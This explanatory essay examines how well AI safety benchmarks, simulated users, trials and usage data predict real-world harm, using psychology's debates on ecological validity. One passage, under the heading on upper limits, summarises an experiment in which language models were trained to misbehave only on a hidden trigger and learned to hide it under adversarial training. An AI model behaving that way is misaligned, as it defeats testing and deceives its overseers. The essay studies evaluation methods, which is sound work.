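# How well laboratory tests of AI systems predict harm in real use

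## How AI systems are tested for harm, and what an effect size reports

AI companies, academic researchers and government institutes test AI systems for harm. Much of this work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a program might give instructions for a crime, encourage a delusion, or make a regular user lonelier. Testers look for these failures using fixed lists of questions, programs that pose as users, and experiments on paid participants. They often report the result as a single number, such as the share of answers judged unsafe or the average change in a loneliness score.

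How well that number predicts what happens in ordinary use is a question of ecological validity. Psychologists have disputed the term, but it now usually means how far a study's conditions and findings hold for the everyday settings the study is meant to inform. Judging it requires knowing what is observed in each kind of test and what the resulting number means.

### Kinds of evidence, from the farthest to the nearest

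Static benchmarks provide the evidence farthest from ordinary use. Researchers give a model a fixed set of prompts (the messages a model receives) and score its outputs, with no human user involved. The scorer is often a second language model following written instructions. Because researchers see only the model's text, they cannot tell whether anyone would have asked the question, believed the answer or acted on it.

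Two scoring methods can give very different results for the same answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated five safety benchmarks into their prompts and scoring methods and tested every combination on 13 openly available models. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's scorer rated 97% of the answers to its own prompts unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe, because it requires specific harmful detail, while the ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any attempt at an answer as unsafe. Readers can seldom check one published score against another. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) catalogued results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

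Benchmark authors may also pick hard cases on purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a test using more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The company's automated grading found that an updated GPT-5 model complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time. OpenAI had selected conversations likely to draw a bad answer, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The remaining 9% is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails suicidal users.

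A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person talking to the system under test. Researchers can use one to observe how the system behaves throughout a conversation, but not how a real person would react. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on the same tasks. The simulators cooperated too readily and lacked realistic frustration, and the systems under test succeeded more often with them than with people. Realism is also hard to define. Clinicians have rated the simulated conversations in *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, but they probably know talk-therapy transcripts best, and people write to chatbots much more directly than they speak to a therapist.

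A controlled trial randomly assigns people to use an AI system or not, or to use different versions of it. Researchers can then observe what happens to the participants, and because assignment is random, they can attribute a difference between the groups to the system. But trials leave out much of ordinary life, since participants often work on short, artificial tasks with one version of one model. Trials are also hard to control. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such trials. The difficulties these experts described included rapidly changing models and participants' uneven experience with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds two problems that an experimenter may never notice. People in the comparison group may start using an AI tool on their own, or the model's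 developer may update it partway through the trial without announcing the change.

A field experiment is a controlled trial that runs while people go about their ordinary activities. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Compared with the shorter break, the longer one reduced loneliness and increased both the number of people participants met in person and the time they spent socialising. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, so the result concerns people who mostly do not use chatbots for company. An experiment like this does not control how participants spend the freed time. It also measures the effects of stopping on habitual users, which may not be the reverse of the effects of starting on new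 users.

Usage data are records of how people use a deployed AI system, so the users, their purposes and their conversations are all real. Companies usually analyse these records in aggregate to protect privacy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The paper refers throughout to the "potential" for distortion because a chat log rarely contains what the user did next. User ratings do not supply that missing evidence, since conversations flagged for moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline.

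In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built their method around the same limit. They detect eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or offering itself as a substitute for human relationships, but they do not treat any single detection as proof of harm. Usage data also lack a comparison group, so they cannot show how the same person would have fared without the chatbot.

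Incident reports start from a harm, or at least from an event that a journalist, a lawyer or a company thought worth recording. They can describe a single case in detail, but they omit unreported cases and the number of people who used the system safely. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use the system, and how often harm occurs per use.

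In an example from Mengesha and colleagues, the number of reported incidents rose while the estimated rate of bad responses fell. They searched a public incident database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, and found two for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They then estimated the totals from percentages published by OpenAI and from figures on chatbot use, such as ChatGPT's weekly user numbers and each platform's share of web traffic. By that estimate, conversations with bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations in which users sought support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of bad responses fell to roughly 0.55 of its earlier level. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot, but the gap between it and the database counts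 explains why Mengesha and colleagues treat those counts only as a lower bound.

### From raw numbers to an effect size

Of all this evidence, only the controlled trial and its field version directly estimate an AI system's average effect on people. Researchers usually define this effect using two potential outcomes for each person. Y(1) is the person's outcome with the AI system, such as a loneliness score after four weeks, and Y(0) is the same person's outcome after the same four weeks without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person experiences only one of the two conditions.

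The average is within reach. The average treatment effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the mean over everyone in the study population. The mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, so this is the same as E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the trial begins. The mean score in the group that uses the system therefore estimates E[Y(1)], the mean score in the other group estimates E[Y(0)], and subtracting one from the other estimates the effect.

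In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 400 adults and randomly assign half of them to talk to a companion chatbot every day for four weeks. The other half get no chatbot. Everyone then fills in a loneliness questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. Higher scores mean more loneliness, and the researchers count 55 or more as severe.

| | Chatbot group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 200 | 200 |
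| Mean loneliness score | 43 | 41 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 10 | 10 |
| People scoring 55 or more | 24 | 16 |
| People who used the chatbot | 150 | 0 |

The **intention-to-treat effect** is the difference in means, 43 − 41 = 2 points. It compares everyone in the two assigned groups, whether or not they followed instructions, so it is the average effect of being told to use the chatbot. If all 200 had used it, the 2 points would also estimate the average treatment effect of use.

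Of the 200 people assigned the chatbot, 50 never opened it. If the chatbot didn't affect the loneliness of those 50, the whole effect came from the other 150, and the average effect on them was 2 ÷ 0.75, or about 2.7 points. Comparing only those 150 with the comparison group would be a mistake, because they chose to use the chatbot and may have differed from the other 50 from the start.

A **standardised effect size** is the effect divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread around their mean. An effect of 2 points with an SD of 10 points is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 SD. This puts studies with different questionnaires on one scale, but the result depends on the spread of scores in each group. The same 2 points would be 0.4 SD in a group whose scores had half the spread.

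Another random draw of 400 people would give a somewhat different estimate. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies between draws, and here it is √(10²/200 + 10²/200) = 1 point. The **95% confidence interval** extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 0.04 to 3.96 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The interval here is compatible with effects from almost zero to nearly twice the estimate.

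The same calculation yields a p-value of about 0.046, meaning that a chatbot with no effect would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 4.6% of trials. That is below the customary threshold of 0.05, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes. Neither the invented trial nor the loneliness result of Zhao and colleagues (p = 0.03) meets that stricter threshold.

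Researchers often use an **odds ratio** to compare a yes-or-no outcome between two groups. The odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it. The odds of a severe loneliness score are 24/176 = 0.136 in the chatbot group and 16/184 = 0.087 in the comparison group, so the odds ratio is 0.136 ÷ 0.087, or about 1.57. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In this example, 12% of the chatbot group and 8% of the comparison group scored as severely lonely, a gap of eight people in 200.

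The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 3.1, so the trial cannot establish whether the chatbot made severe loneliness more or less common. The severe cases matter most, but the trial had only 40 of them. The average shift of 2 points does not resolve this, because it would be the same if every person had shifted by 2 points or if 20 people had shifted by 20 points and the rest not at all.

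### Four kinds of validity

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for stating a trial's result without overstating it. The invented trial's result would read roughly as follows: among the adults recruited, assignment to daily use of this chatbot raised loneliness by an estimated 2 points (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 3.96) over four weeks, compared with no chatbot. Any broader claim needs more evidence. The methodologists William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell grouped the ways such a claim can be wrong into four categories.

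- **Statistical conclusion validity** concerns whether the numbers support the claimed effect and its claimed size. The invented trial does passably for the mean score and badly for the severe cases.
- **Internal validity** concerns whether the AI system caused the difference within the study. It suffers if, for instance, the loneliest people in one group drop out before the final questionnaire.
- **Construct validity** concerns whether a measure captures the thing that its authors say it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that accuracy scores on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, rank models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do.
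- **External validity** concerns whether a causal finding holds for other people, settings, treatments, outcomes and times.

Construct validity matters for benchmarks as much as for trials, and benchmarks are often weak on it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found recurring faults in how the benchmarks' designers defined, tested and scored what they set out to measure.

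### The step from test to world

Suppose a regulator reads the invented trial and concludes that the chatbot is harming the people who use it. That conclusion, like any inference from a test result to harm in real use, depends on five premises:

1. The test measures the harm itself, or a cause of it.
2. The test conditions resemble ordinary use.
3. The participants resemble the system's users.
4. The average speaks for the people at risk.
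5. The result still holds for the current model.

Each premise can fail while the other four hold.

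## What ecological validity means

When researchers say that a study lacks ecological validity, they usually mean that its conditions do not resemble ordinary life. Egon Brunswik, the Berkeley psychologist who coined the term in the 1940s, meant something narrower and measurable. The change of meaning matters for AI testing because a test can resemble life without predicting it, and vice versa.

### Brunswik's cues and Brunswik's experiments

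Brunswik studied how people and animals judge things they cannot observe directly. A shopper, for example, judges whether a banana is ripe by its colour. Brunswik called the colour a cue, and its ecological validity is the correlation between the cue and the property it indicates, in this case ripeness.

Suppose a crate holds 100 bananas, 50 of them ripe. If 45 of the ripe bananas are yellow and only 5 of the unripe ones are, the correlation between being yellow and being ripe is 0.8, so colour has high ecological validity as a cue to ripeness. If 25 ripe and 25 unripe bananas carry a shop's sticker, the correlation between having a sticker and being ripe is 0, so the sticker has no ecological validity as a cue.

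These figures describe one crate. In a shop where all the bananas are yellow but only some are ripe, colour doesn't help anyone choose. If an experimenter showed people bananas specially prepared so that colour had nothing to do with ripeness, their skill at judging ripeness by colour would be useless, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that people are bad at judging fruit.

To avoid such mistakes, Brunswik proposed **representative design**, which requires researchers to sample a study's situations from those people actually meet. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, presents this as applying ordinary sampling logic to an experiment's tasks and materials, which had been neglected. Psychologists recruited participants carefully, because a finding about one group may not hold for another, but they generalised freely to tasks and materials that nobody had sampled. Brunswik called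 this a double standard. In studies of how well people judge character, for instance, several hundred participants might all rate the same person. The result supports a claim about how people like the participants judge that person, but provides almost no evidence about how well people judge others in general.

Animal research had the same fault. In the rat mazes of the 1930s, one path always led to food and the other never did, but few signs outside the laboratory are that reliable. In 1939 Brunswik published an experiment that varied how often a path led to food. He found that the degree of uncertainty affected what the rats learned, but the leading learning theorists ignored his experiment.

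Critics objected that nobody can sample situations. Hammond replied that recordings were making this easier, since a researcher could show weather forecasters recordings of real radar displays and study their judgments. Chatbot testers can use logs of real conversations in a similar way. The prompts in a benchmark are its situations, so a score supports claims only about the kind of prompt the designers sampled.

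### How the phrase came to mean "like real life"

By the 1970s writers were applying the term to whole experiments. Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who studied how participants guess what an experimenter wants from them, wrote in 1970 about the ecological validity of the psychological experiment. In 1977 the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner defined ecological validity as the extent to which participants experience an environment as having the properties the investigator assumes it has. By that standard, an unfamiliar laboratory room is well suited to studying how a child reacts to strange surroundings, but not how the child behaves at home, because the strangeness makes young children more anxious and less socially competent.

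The cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser did the most to spread the popular sense of the term. In 1976 he warned that an experiment's artificial situation may differ from the everyday world in crucial ways, making the results irrelevant to what the researcher wanted to explain.

Clinical neuropsychologists stayed closer to Brunswik's meaning. They use ecological validity for how well a patient's score on a memory or attention test predicts trouble with everyday tasks such as cooking or shopping. They call the resemblance between a test's demands and those of daily life verisimilitude, which *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* describes as a matter of judgement with no empirical indicator. A safety benchmark could also have ecological validity in the predictive sense. In Brunswik's terms, the score would be the cue and harm in use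 would be the property of the world, and the correlation between them could be measured.

Hammond protested that the popular usage had confused Brunswik's two ideas and damaged both. People who asked for more ecological validity were asking for representative design, usually without having heard of it. But they left out the hard part, which is specifying what to sample from. The phrase "real world" doesn't specify this, because a laboratory, a hospital ward and a bus queue are all part of the world.

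Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, found the same vagueness two decades later. They list eleven things that psychologists have called ecologically valid, including stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and data, often without defining the term. Psychologists who do define it tend to say that a valid study is natural or complex, whereas the laboratory is artificial or simple.

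Neither contrast is easy to apply. In 1899 Wesley Mills complained that Edward Thorndike's cats, shut in small puzzle boxes, could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without naming anything in particular that was wrong with them. Complexity is also hard to judge. Vision scientists often show people a Gabor patch, a blurred patch of stripes. A short formula describes the patch completely, but the brain's response to it is hard to explain.

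Holleman and colleagues recommend describing the context instead. One experiment, presented as a study of "real-world" interaction, recorded where pairs of people looked while they baked a cake together. Holleman and colleagues would describe it as a study of cake-baking attention, and would leave open whether people look at each other the same way when they share a meal or sit in a waiting room.

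### Looking like life and engaging people

Social psychologists have more exact terms for resemblance. In 1968, Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith distinguished **mundane realism** from **experimental realism**. Mundane realism is the extent to which events in a study resemble events in everyday life. Experimental realism is the extent to which participants take the study seriously and react as they would to something that mattered to them.

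Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments had little mundane realism (resemblance to everyday life) but a great deal of experimental realism (psychological involvement). Scientists hardly ever tell people to give a stranger electric shocks, yet many participants sweated and trembled as they obeyed. A chatbot study can easily have the reverse problem if participants use a perfect copy of a commercial app on their own phones but discuss a marital crisis that the researchers invented for them.

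Engagement seems a better guide than surface realism to whether a result will generalise. Leonard Berkowitz and Edward Donnerstein argued in *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) that generalisation depends more on the meaning participants give to the situation and their own actions than on how closely the situation resembles real life. They added that whether a particular result generalises is an empirical question. Even so, researchers often rely on realism instead of testing this. *Ecological Validity, External Validity, and Mundane Realism in Hearing Science* describes a field in which people now tacitly treat realism and generalisability as the same thing.

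The invented trial, in which a companion chatbot raised loneliness by 2 points in four weeks, could be weak in any one of these respects without being weak in the others.

| Term | Question | Possible fault in the chatbot trial |
|---|---|---|
| Mundane realism | Does the procedure look like everyday use? | Participants chat at a laboratory desk at fixed hours |
| Experimental realism | Are participants as involved as they would be in life? | They chat because the instructions require it and have nothing they want to discuss |
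| Construct validity | Does the questionnaire capture loneliness? | It partly captures boredom |
| External validity | Does the causal finding hold for other people, settings, treatments, outcomes and times? | The effect vanishes with a different chatbot |
| Ecological validity | Do the conditions and findings hold for the everyday settings that the researchers want to learn about? | Ordinary users chat late at night instead of phoning a friend, and participants did not |

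The last two rows, external validity and ecological validity, overlap. External validity covers any extension of a causal finding, including one from a laboratory in Ohio to a laboratory in Japan. Ecological validity concerns everyday settings and covers both the study's conditions and its result. In *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, Kvavilashvili and Ellis split ecological validity into representativeness (the study resembles the everyday phenomenon) and generalisability (the result holds there). They consider generalisability more important, and it differs so little from external validity that they doubt psychologists needed the term "ecological validity".

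### Hard cases from the study of memory

Psychologists who study memory argued over these distinctions for some twenty years. In 1978 Neisser opened a conference by telling them that they had hardly ever studied anything interesting or socially important about memory. Many researchers were already moving out of the laboratory to study eyewitnesses, missed appointments and childhood memories. Banaji and Crowder (1989) attacked this movement in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*. They accepted that the best studies combine lifelike methods with general results, but if researchers could have only one, they preferred general results from artificial methods to lifelike methods without general results.

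One of their examples of a lifelike study that failed was about real traffic accidents. The investigator interviewed people who had been in a crash or had seen one, then asked about their stereotypes of drivers. Those with the most extreme beliefs about a driver's age or sex recalled fewer physical details and said more about the people involved. But the investigator measured the stereotypes only after the accident, which may have shaped them. Nobody knew what each witness had actually seen, and drivers could be compared with witnesses in only 13 of 500 cases. The setting was very natural, but the study did not establish a causal finding that could be applied to another setting.

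In a second example, a researcher on a 47-day bicycle tour of Scandinavia with his wife counted small events, such as postcards sent and traveller's cheques cashed. About three months later, his wife estimated how often each of 27 kinds of event had occurred. She was remembering a real holiday, but the data came from one person and one trip. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel show formally that generalising a causal claim requires internal, construct and external validity. A natural setting does not guarantee any of the three.

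The spacing effect is the best example of a result from an artificial task that also holds in ordinary settings. In 1897 Adolf Jost had people repeat lists of nonsense syllables 24 times. Recall was three times as good when they did two repetitions a day for twelve days as when they did eight a day for three days. Learning nonsense syllables resembles almost nothing in ordinary life, but Kvavilashvili and Ellis cite later studies that found broadly the same advantage for foreign vocabulary, for spelling and multiplication in classrooms, for lectures on statistics, and for postal workers learning to type postcodes.

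Sometimes the explanation for a laboratory result also applies outside the laboratory, and it leads to a prediction about everyday life that nobody would otherwise have thought to test. Alan Baddeley and colleagues found in the laboratory that people can hold fewer words in mind when the words take longer to say. Two other researchers noticed that the Welsh names for digits take longer to say than the English ones. They predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would score lower on the digit-repetition part of an intelligence test, and on no other part. Banaji and Crowder report that field studies confirmed the prediction.

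The replies filled much of an issue of *American Psychologist* in 1991. Some contributors sided with Neisser and some with Banaji and Crowder, but most regarded the two approaches as complementary. Endel Tulving, a prominent memory researcher, called the debate "little more than a tempest in the teapot". Kvavilashvili and Ellis later judged that Banaji and Crowder had attacked a position nobody held. Neisser had written as early as 1976 that laboratory experiments should continue, with more attention to the variables that matter in daily life. Critics also complained that Banaji and Crowder had picked weak studies to represent the whole movement.

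Those complaints are fair, but they don't refute the main argument, since Kvavilashvili and Ellis themselves rank generalisability above resemblance. They also observe that the spacing effect was one of the few artificial findings that had been tested in everyday settings. Its success there therefore tells us little about the rest. Banaji and Crowder, too, wanted researchers to test laboratory principles "assiduously" outside the laboratory.

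### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) went further and argued that many experiments do not need to generalise at all.

1. A lack of external validity is a fault only if someone means to extend the finding itself to other people or settings.
2. Many experimenters have no such intention. They want to know whether a theory's prediction about the laboratory comes true, or whether something can happen at all.
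3. To test a theory, they need conditions for which the theory makes a definite prediction, however odd those conditions are. To show that something can happen, they need only make it happen.
4. It is therefore no objection to such an experiment that its conditions do not resemble life.

Mook's example was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a figure covered in terry cloth rather than a bare wire one that gave milk. Harlow concluded that relief from hunger cannot explain an infant's attachment to its mother. This theoretical conclusion applies outside the laboratory, although wild monkeys never encounter either figure and Harlow did not claim that they would prefer cloth to wire. Mook added that artificial conditions can strengthen a generalisation, for example when an effect appears in surroundings that should have prevented it.

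Chow (1987) argued in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation* that resembling an everyday event can make a test worse. Suppose a road is wet, either because it rained or because someone washed it. Wet streets in the next town look much like the road, but they could have been washed too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a road, but they are much stronger evidence of rain. If two theories were designed to explain the same everyday event, an observation very like that event will rarely help us choose between them.

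Mook's argument depends mainly on its second step, which is about purpose. Chow contrasts theory-testing with an agricultural trial, in which the experimenter spreads the same fertiliser that farmers may later buy. The result guides what farmers do, so the soil and seed have to be representative. Most trials of AI systems are like the agricultural trial. The chatbot being tested is the product itself, or a version of it, and the reader wants to know how it will affect customers. Mook's defence does cover a demonstration in which testers lead a chatbot into encouraging a delusion. The demonstration proves that the chatbot can do this but does not estimate how often it will.

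The theory-testing defence also has a limit that Mook's examples do not show. Researchers may build a theory from laboratory effects, use it to design the next experiment, and repeat this for years. Each result then fits the theory, but the theory may still describe nothing outside the laboratory.

### Can an artificial test set an upper limit on harm?

An artificial test can also serve as a worst case. Engineers load a bridge more heavily than traffic ever will, and if it stands, they conclude that it can carry traffic. Similarly, if a chatbot does little harm under conditions worse than any real user would meet, it should do even less in ordinary use. This reasoning holds only if the test meets four conditions.

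- **Strongest dose.** Participants meet the harmful behaviour at least as intensely as any ordinary user does.
- **Most susceptible people.** The participants are at least as easily harmed as the most vulnerable users, and the researchers report the result for them separately, so that an average cannot hide it.
- **Longest exposure.** The test lasts at least as long as the heaviest users keep going, or long enough for any harm that builds up slowly to appear.
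- **Full elicitation.** The testers bring out the worst behaviour that any user could bring out of the model, by accident or on purpose.

Even then, the argument works only if more of each ingredient means more harm, which is true for bridges but may not be true for people. Crude flattery may put a person on guard where mild flattery would have worked, so the strongest dose is not necessarily the most harmful. The outcome measure must also be able to detect the harm in question, since results from a loneliness questionnaire can't set an upper limit on financial loss.

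The invented chatbot trial meets none of the four conditions. It recruited ordinary adults, ran for four weeks and used the chatbot unmodified. Its headline effect of 2 points is not an upper limit even for the average participant who used the chatbot, for whom the estimate was about 2.7 points. The headline effect is not a lower limit either, because paid participants may read every reply carefully and be swayed by arguments that an ordinary user would skim. A trial can exaggerate an effect in this way and still miss harms that are too slow or too rare to show up.

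The worst-case argument is more promising for tests on a model alone, because testers can push the model as hard as they like without hurting anyone. If the conversations in OpenAI's suicide and self-harm test were harder than average and the grader missed few failures, the 9% failure rate is a plausible upper limit on the rate in average conversations on those topics. This is a limit on the rate of bad answers, which is different from the amount of harm.

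Full elicitation is also hard to confirm. When testers fail to make a model misbehave, the model may be unable to, or the testers may not have found how to make it do so. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against hostile prompts taught the models to hide it better. A tester who did not know the trigger could have run thousands of prompts without seeing the misbehaviour.

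The other three conditions involve human participants, so research ethics is an obstacle. Ethics committees require researchers to keep risks low and in proportion to the benefits, to let participants leave when they wish, and to stop a trial that is hurting people. No committee should approve a true worst-case test of whether chatbots worsen delusions, which would assign people with a history of psychosis to a chatbot built to agree with them and keep them talking to it for months. Informed consent is another obstacle, because people who know that a chatbot may mislead them are harder to mislead.

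Starace and colleagues propose rules for research on deceptive AI. They would score each project on how severe and how reversible the possible harm is, how many people it could reach, how vulnerable those people are, and how many of five ethical principles its misuse could violate. The worst single score would determine which of four levels of safeguards applies. At the third level, researchers would have to develop ways to detect and counter the deception alongside the deception itself. At the fourth, they would have to notify a regulator and submit to outside security audits. When Starace and colleagues tried the scheme on eight case studies, it consistently placed the more lifelike deceptive mechanisms at the higher levels, so the rules would most restrict the studies closest to real deception.

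Human trials can most easily set an upper limit on harm when the harm is minor. Researchers can ethically expose people to a chatbot designed to be as irritating as possible, for as long as they will tolerate it, and so learn the worst that irritation can do. They cannot ethically push people toward suicide or psychosis, so a reassuring trial of harms like these shows only that the chatbot did little damage to the people, and at the levels of exposure, that the ethics committee allowed.

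### A definition that can be checked

Holleman and colleagues think that a good description of the context would make the term "ecological validity" unnecessary. The term is too common to drop, but its definition can require such a description. A study has ecological validity *for a stated claim* to the extent that its conditions and findings hold for the people, tasks, settings, outcomes and period specified in the claim.

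"This was an ecologically valid study of companion chatbots" names none of these. A claim that someone could check would look more like this:

- **People:** adults who already use a companion chatbot on most days
- **Tasks:** conversations about their own lives, which they start when they feel like it
- **Settings:** at home, on their own phones, with friends and other apps within reach
- **Outcomes:** loneliness score and hours spent with other people
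- **Period:** the next six months, on the model versions released in that time

The invented trial measured one of the two outcomes. Its participants were newly recruited and chatted daily because they were told to, and it lasted four weeks. Using it to support this claim would require separate evidence that established users respond as new ones do, that chatting on instruction has the same effect as chatting by choice, and that the effect does not change between the first month and the sixth.

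## How often laboratory findings have held in the field

Researchers were comparing laboratory results with field results long before chatbots existed. Across many topics the two agree fairly well, in that causes with larger effects in the laboratory tend to have larger effects outside it. Individual findings are less reliable. Some effects stayed the same size in the field, some shrank to almost nothing, and some reversed.

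### The record in psychology

In 1999 Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman collected 38 pairs of effects from 21 meta-analyses, which average the results of many earlier studies. Each pair gave the average effect for one topic in the laboratory and in the field, both in standard deviations. The correlation between the laboratory and field effects was 0.73, and the three psychologists concluded that researchers were mostly discovering truths rather than trivialities in the laboratory. The two effects in a pair could still differ a great deal.

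| Topic | Laboratory effect (SD) | Field effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity and aggression | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Loss of individual effort when working in a group | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Competitive, impatient ("Type A") personality and aggression | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Ingratiating behaviour, such as flattery, and the evaluations it earns | 0.38 | −0.07 |

The personality effect was nearly three times as large in the field. Anderson and his co-authors' general explanation for such cases was that laboratory participants are often students who resemble one another, so differences in personality show up less.

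Gregory Mitchell's *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012) repeated an earlier comparison of laboratory and field results on a larger scale, using 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. Some of the comparisons were between hypothetical and real events rather than between the laboratory and the field. The overall correlation was 0.71, or 0.64 with one extreme pair included. The field effect ran in the opposite direction to the laboratory effect in 30 of the 215 comparisons where a reversal was possible (14%).

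The overall figure depended heavily on one subfield. In industrial-organisational psychology, the study of people at work, the correlation was 0.89 and only 2 of 71 effects changed sign. In social psychology, it was 0.53 and 21 of 80 effects changed sign. For laboratory studies of differences between men and women, the correlation was only 0.28.

Part of the explanation is that social psychologists study smaller effects. *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?* (Fradera, 2012) points out that small effects can change sign much more easily than large ones. About 23% of Mitchell's small laboratory effects changed sign in the field, compared with 6% of the medium ones and 3% of the large ones. Some of those reversals may be due to chance, because an estimate close to zero can fall on either side of it. Even among medium-sized effects alone, however, the correlation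 between laboratory and field results was 0.84 in industrial-organisational psychology and 0.57 in social psychology, so effect size does not explain the whole difference.

Mitchell suspected that the rest had to do with how the two groups design experiments. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, he said that researchers who study work "try to bring the field into the lab", while social psychologists try to evoke the same thoughts and feelings with different materials. If he is right, surface resemblance matters more than Berkowitz and Donnerstein thought. They argued that generalisation depends mainly on what a situation means to participants. Mitchell did not test his idea, and he offered other explanations, including that industrial-organisational psychologists may build on the sturdier findings from basic research.

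### Why a high correlation does not validate one effect size

A correlation shows whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together, but it ignores their scale. Suppose four laboratory effects are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 SD. If every field effect is half as large, the correlation is still a perfect 1. The correlation is also 1 if every field effect is 0.3 SD lower, but the smallest effect then falls from 0.2 to −0.1, which means a treatment that helped in the laboratory does harm in the field.

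Mitchell's data show that a laboratory effect can differ widely from the field effect in a single case. He expressed each effect as a correlation between cause and outcome, and the average was 0.17 (roughly 0.35 SD) in both settings. Laboratory and field effects differed by only 0.01 on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of 0.18. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of field effects will fall within 0.35 of the laboratory effect. For an average laboratory effect of 0.17, that range runs from about −0.2, a moderate effect in the wrong direction, to about 0.5, three times the expected effect.

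Both reviews also drew on a favourable sample. A topic gets a meta-analysis only after many researchers have studied it, which they tend to do when the early experiments work. Averaging many studies also cancels out the peculiarities of individual studies. A new result from a single trial has neither advantage, so it probably deserves less trust than a correlation of 0.7 suggests.

Mitchell complained that researchers cited the 1999 review as a reason to expect their own new findings to generalise, and others later cited his own paper the same way. Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) quotes a leading textbook that cites Mitchell as evidence that field effects have mirrored laboratory effects in many areas. The textbook adds that this holds especially for large effects, but leaves out the effects that reversed in the field.

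*Do effect sizes in psychology laboratory experiments mean anything in reality?* takes the opposite position, that laboratory effect sizes do not reliably predict real ones and therefore do not matter. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.89 correlation for studies of work, but it is a reasonable warning about small effects in social psychology, the field that includes many studies of how chatbots affect people. Mitchell advised judging generalisability "finding by finding, setting by setting".

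### One city, one newspaper, two experiments

In most comparisons of laboratory and field results, the two studies usually differ in their participants, materials and dates as well as their settings, so nobody can tell which difference affected the results. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, dealt with this by randomly assigning 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, to a laboratory or field experiment in the same few weeks.

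In the field experiment, half of the 6,000 households received a free Sunday subscription to the local newspaper. All 6,000 got a questionnaire by post about a week after the first paper arrived, and 1,135 people returned it. In the laboratory experiment, 417 of the 6,000 people invited came to a university computer room. Half of them were asked to read four stories from the same Sunday papers, most of which criticized the state governor's budget plans. Everyone then answered the same questions as the field participants.

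Reading the stories in the laboratory lowered approval of the governor from 32% to 23%. In the field, approval was 27% among people who were sent the newspaper and 26% among those who were not. Of 17 outcomes, six shifted detectably only in the laboratory, one only in the field, and ten in neither.

A significant result in one setting and a null result in the other do not prove that the settings differ, so Jerit and colleagues also tested the differences directly. Four of the six differences were significant, three of them only at a lenient threshold of 0.10. On average, laboratory effects were about 3 percentage points larger, and the gap was widest on the topics the stories covered most. On topics the stories never mentioned, such as approval of President Obama, neither experiment showed an effect.

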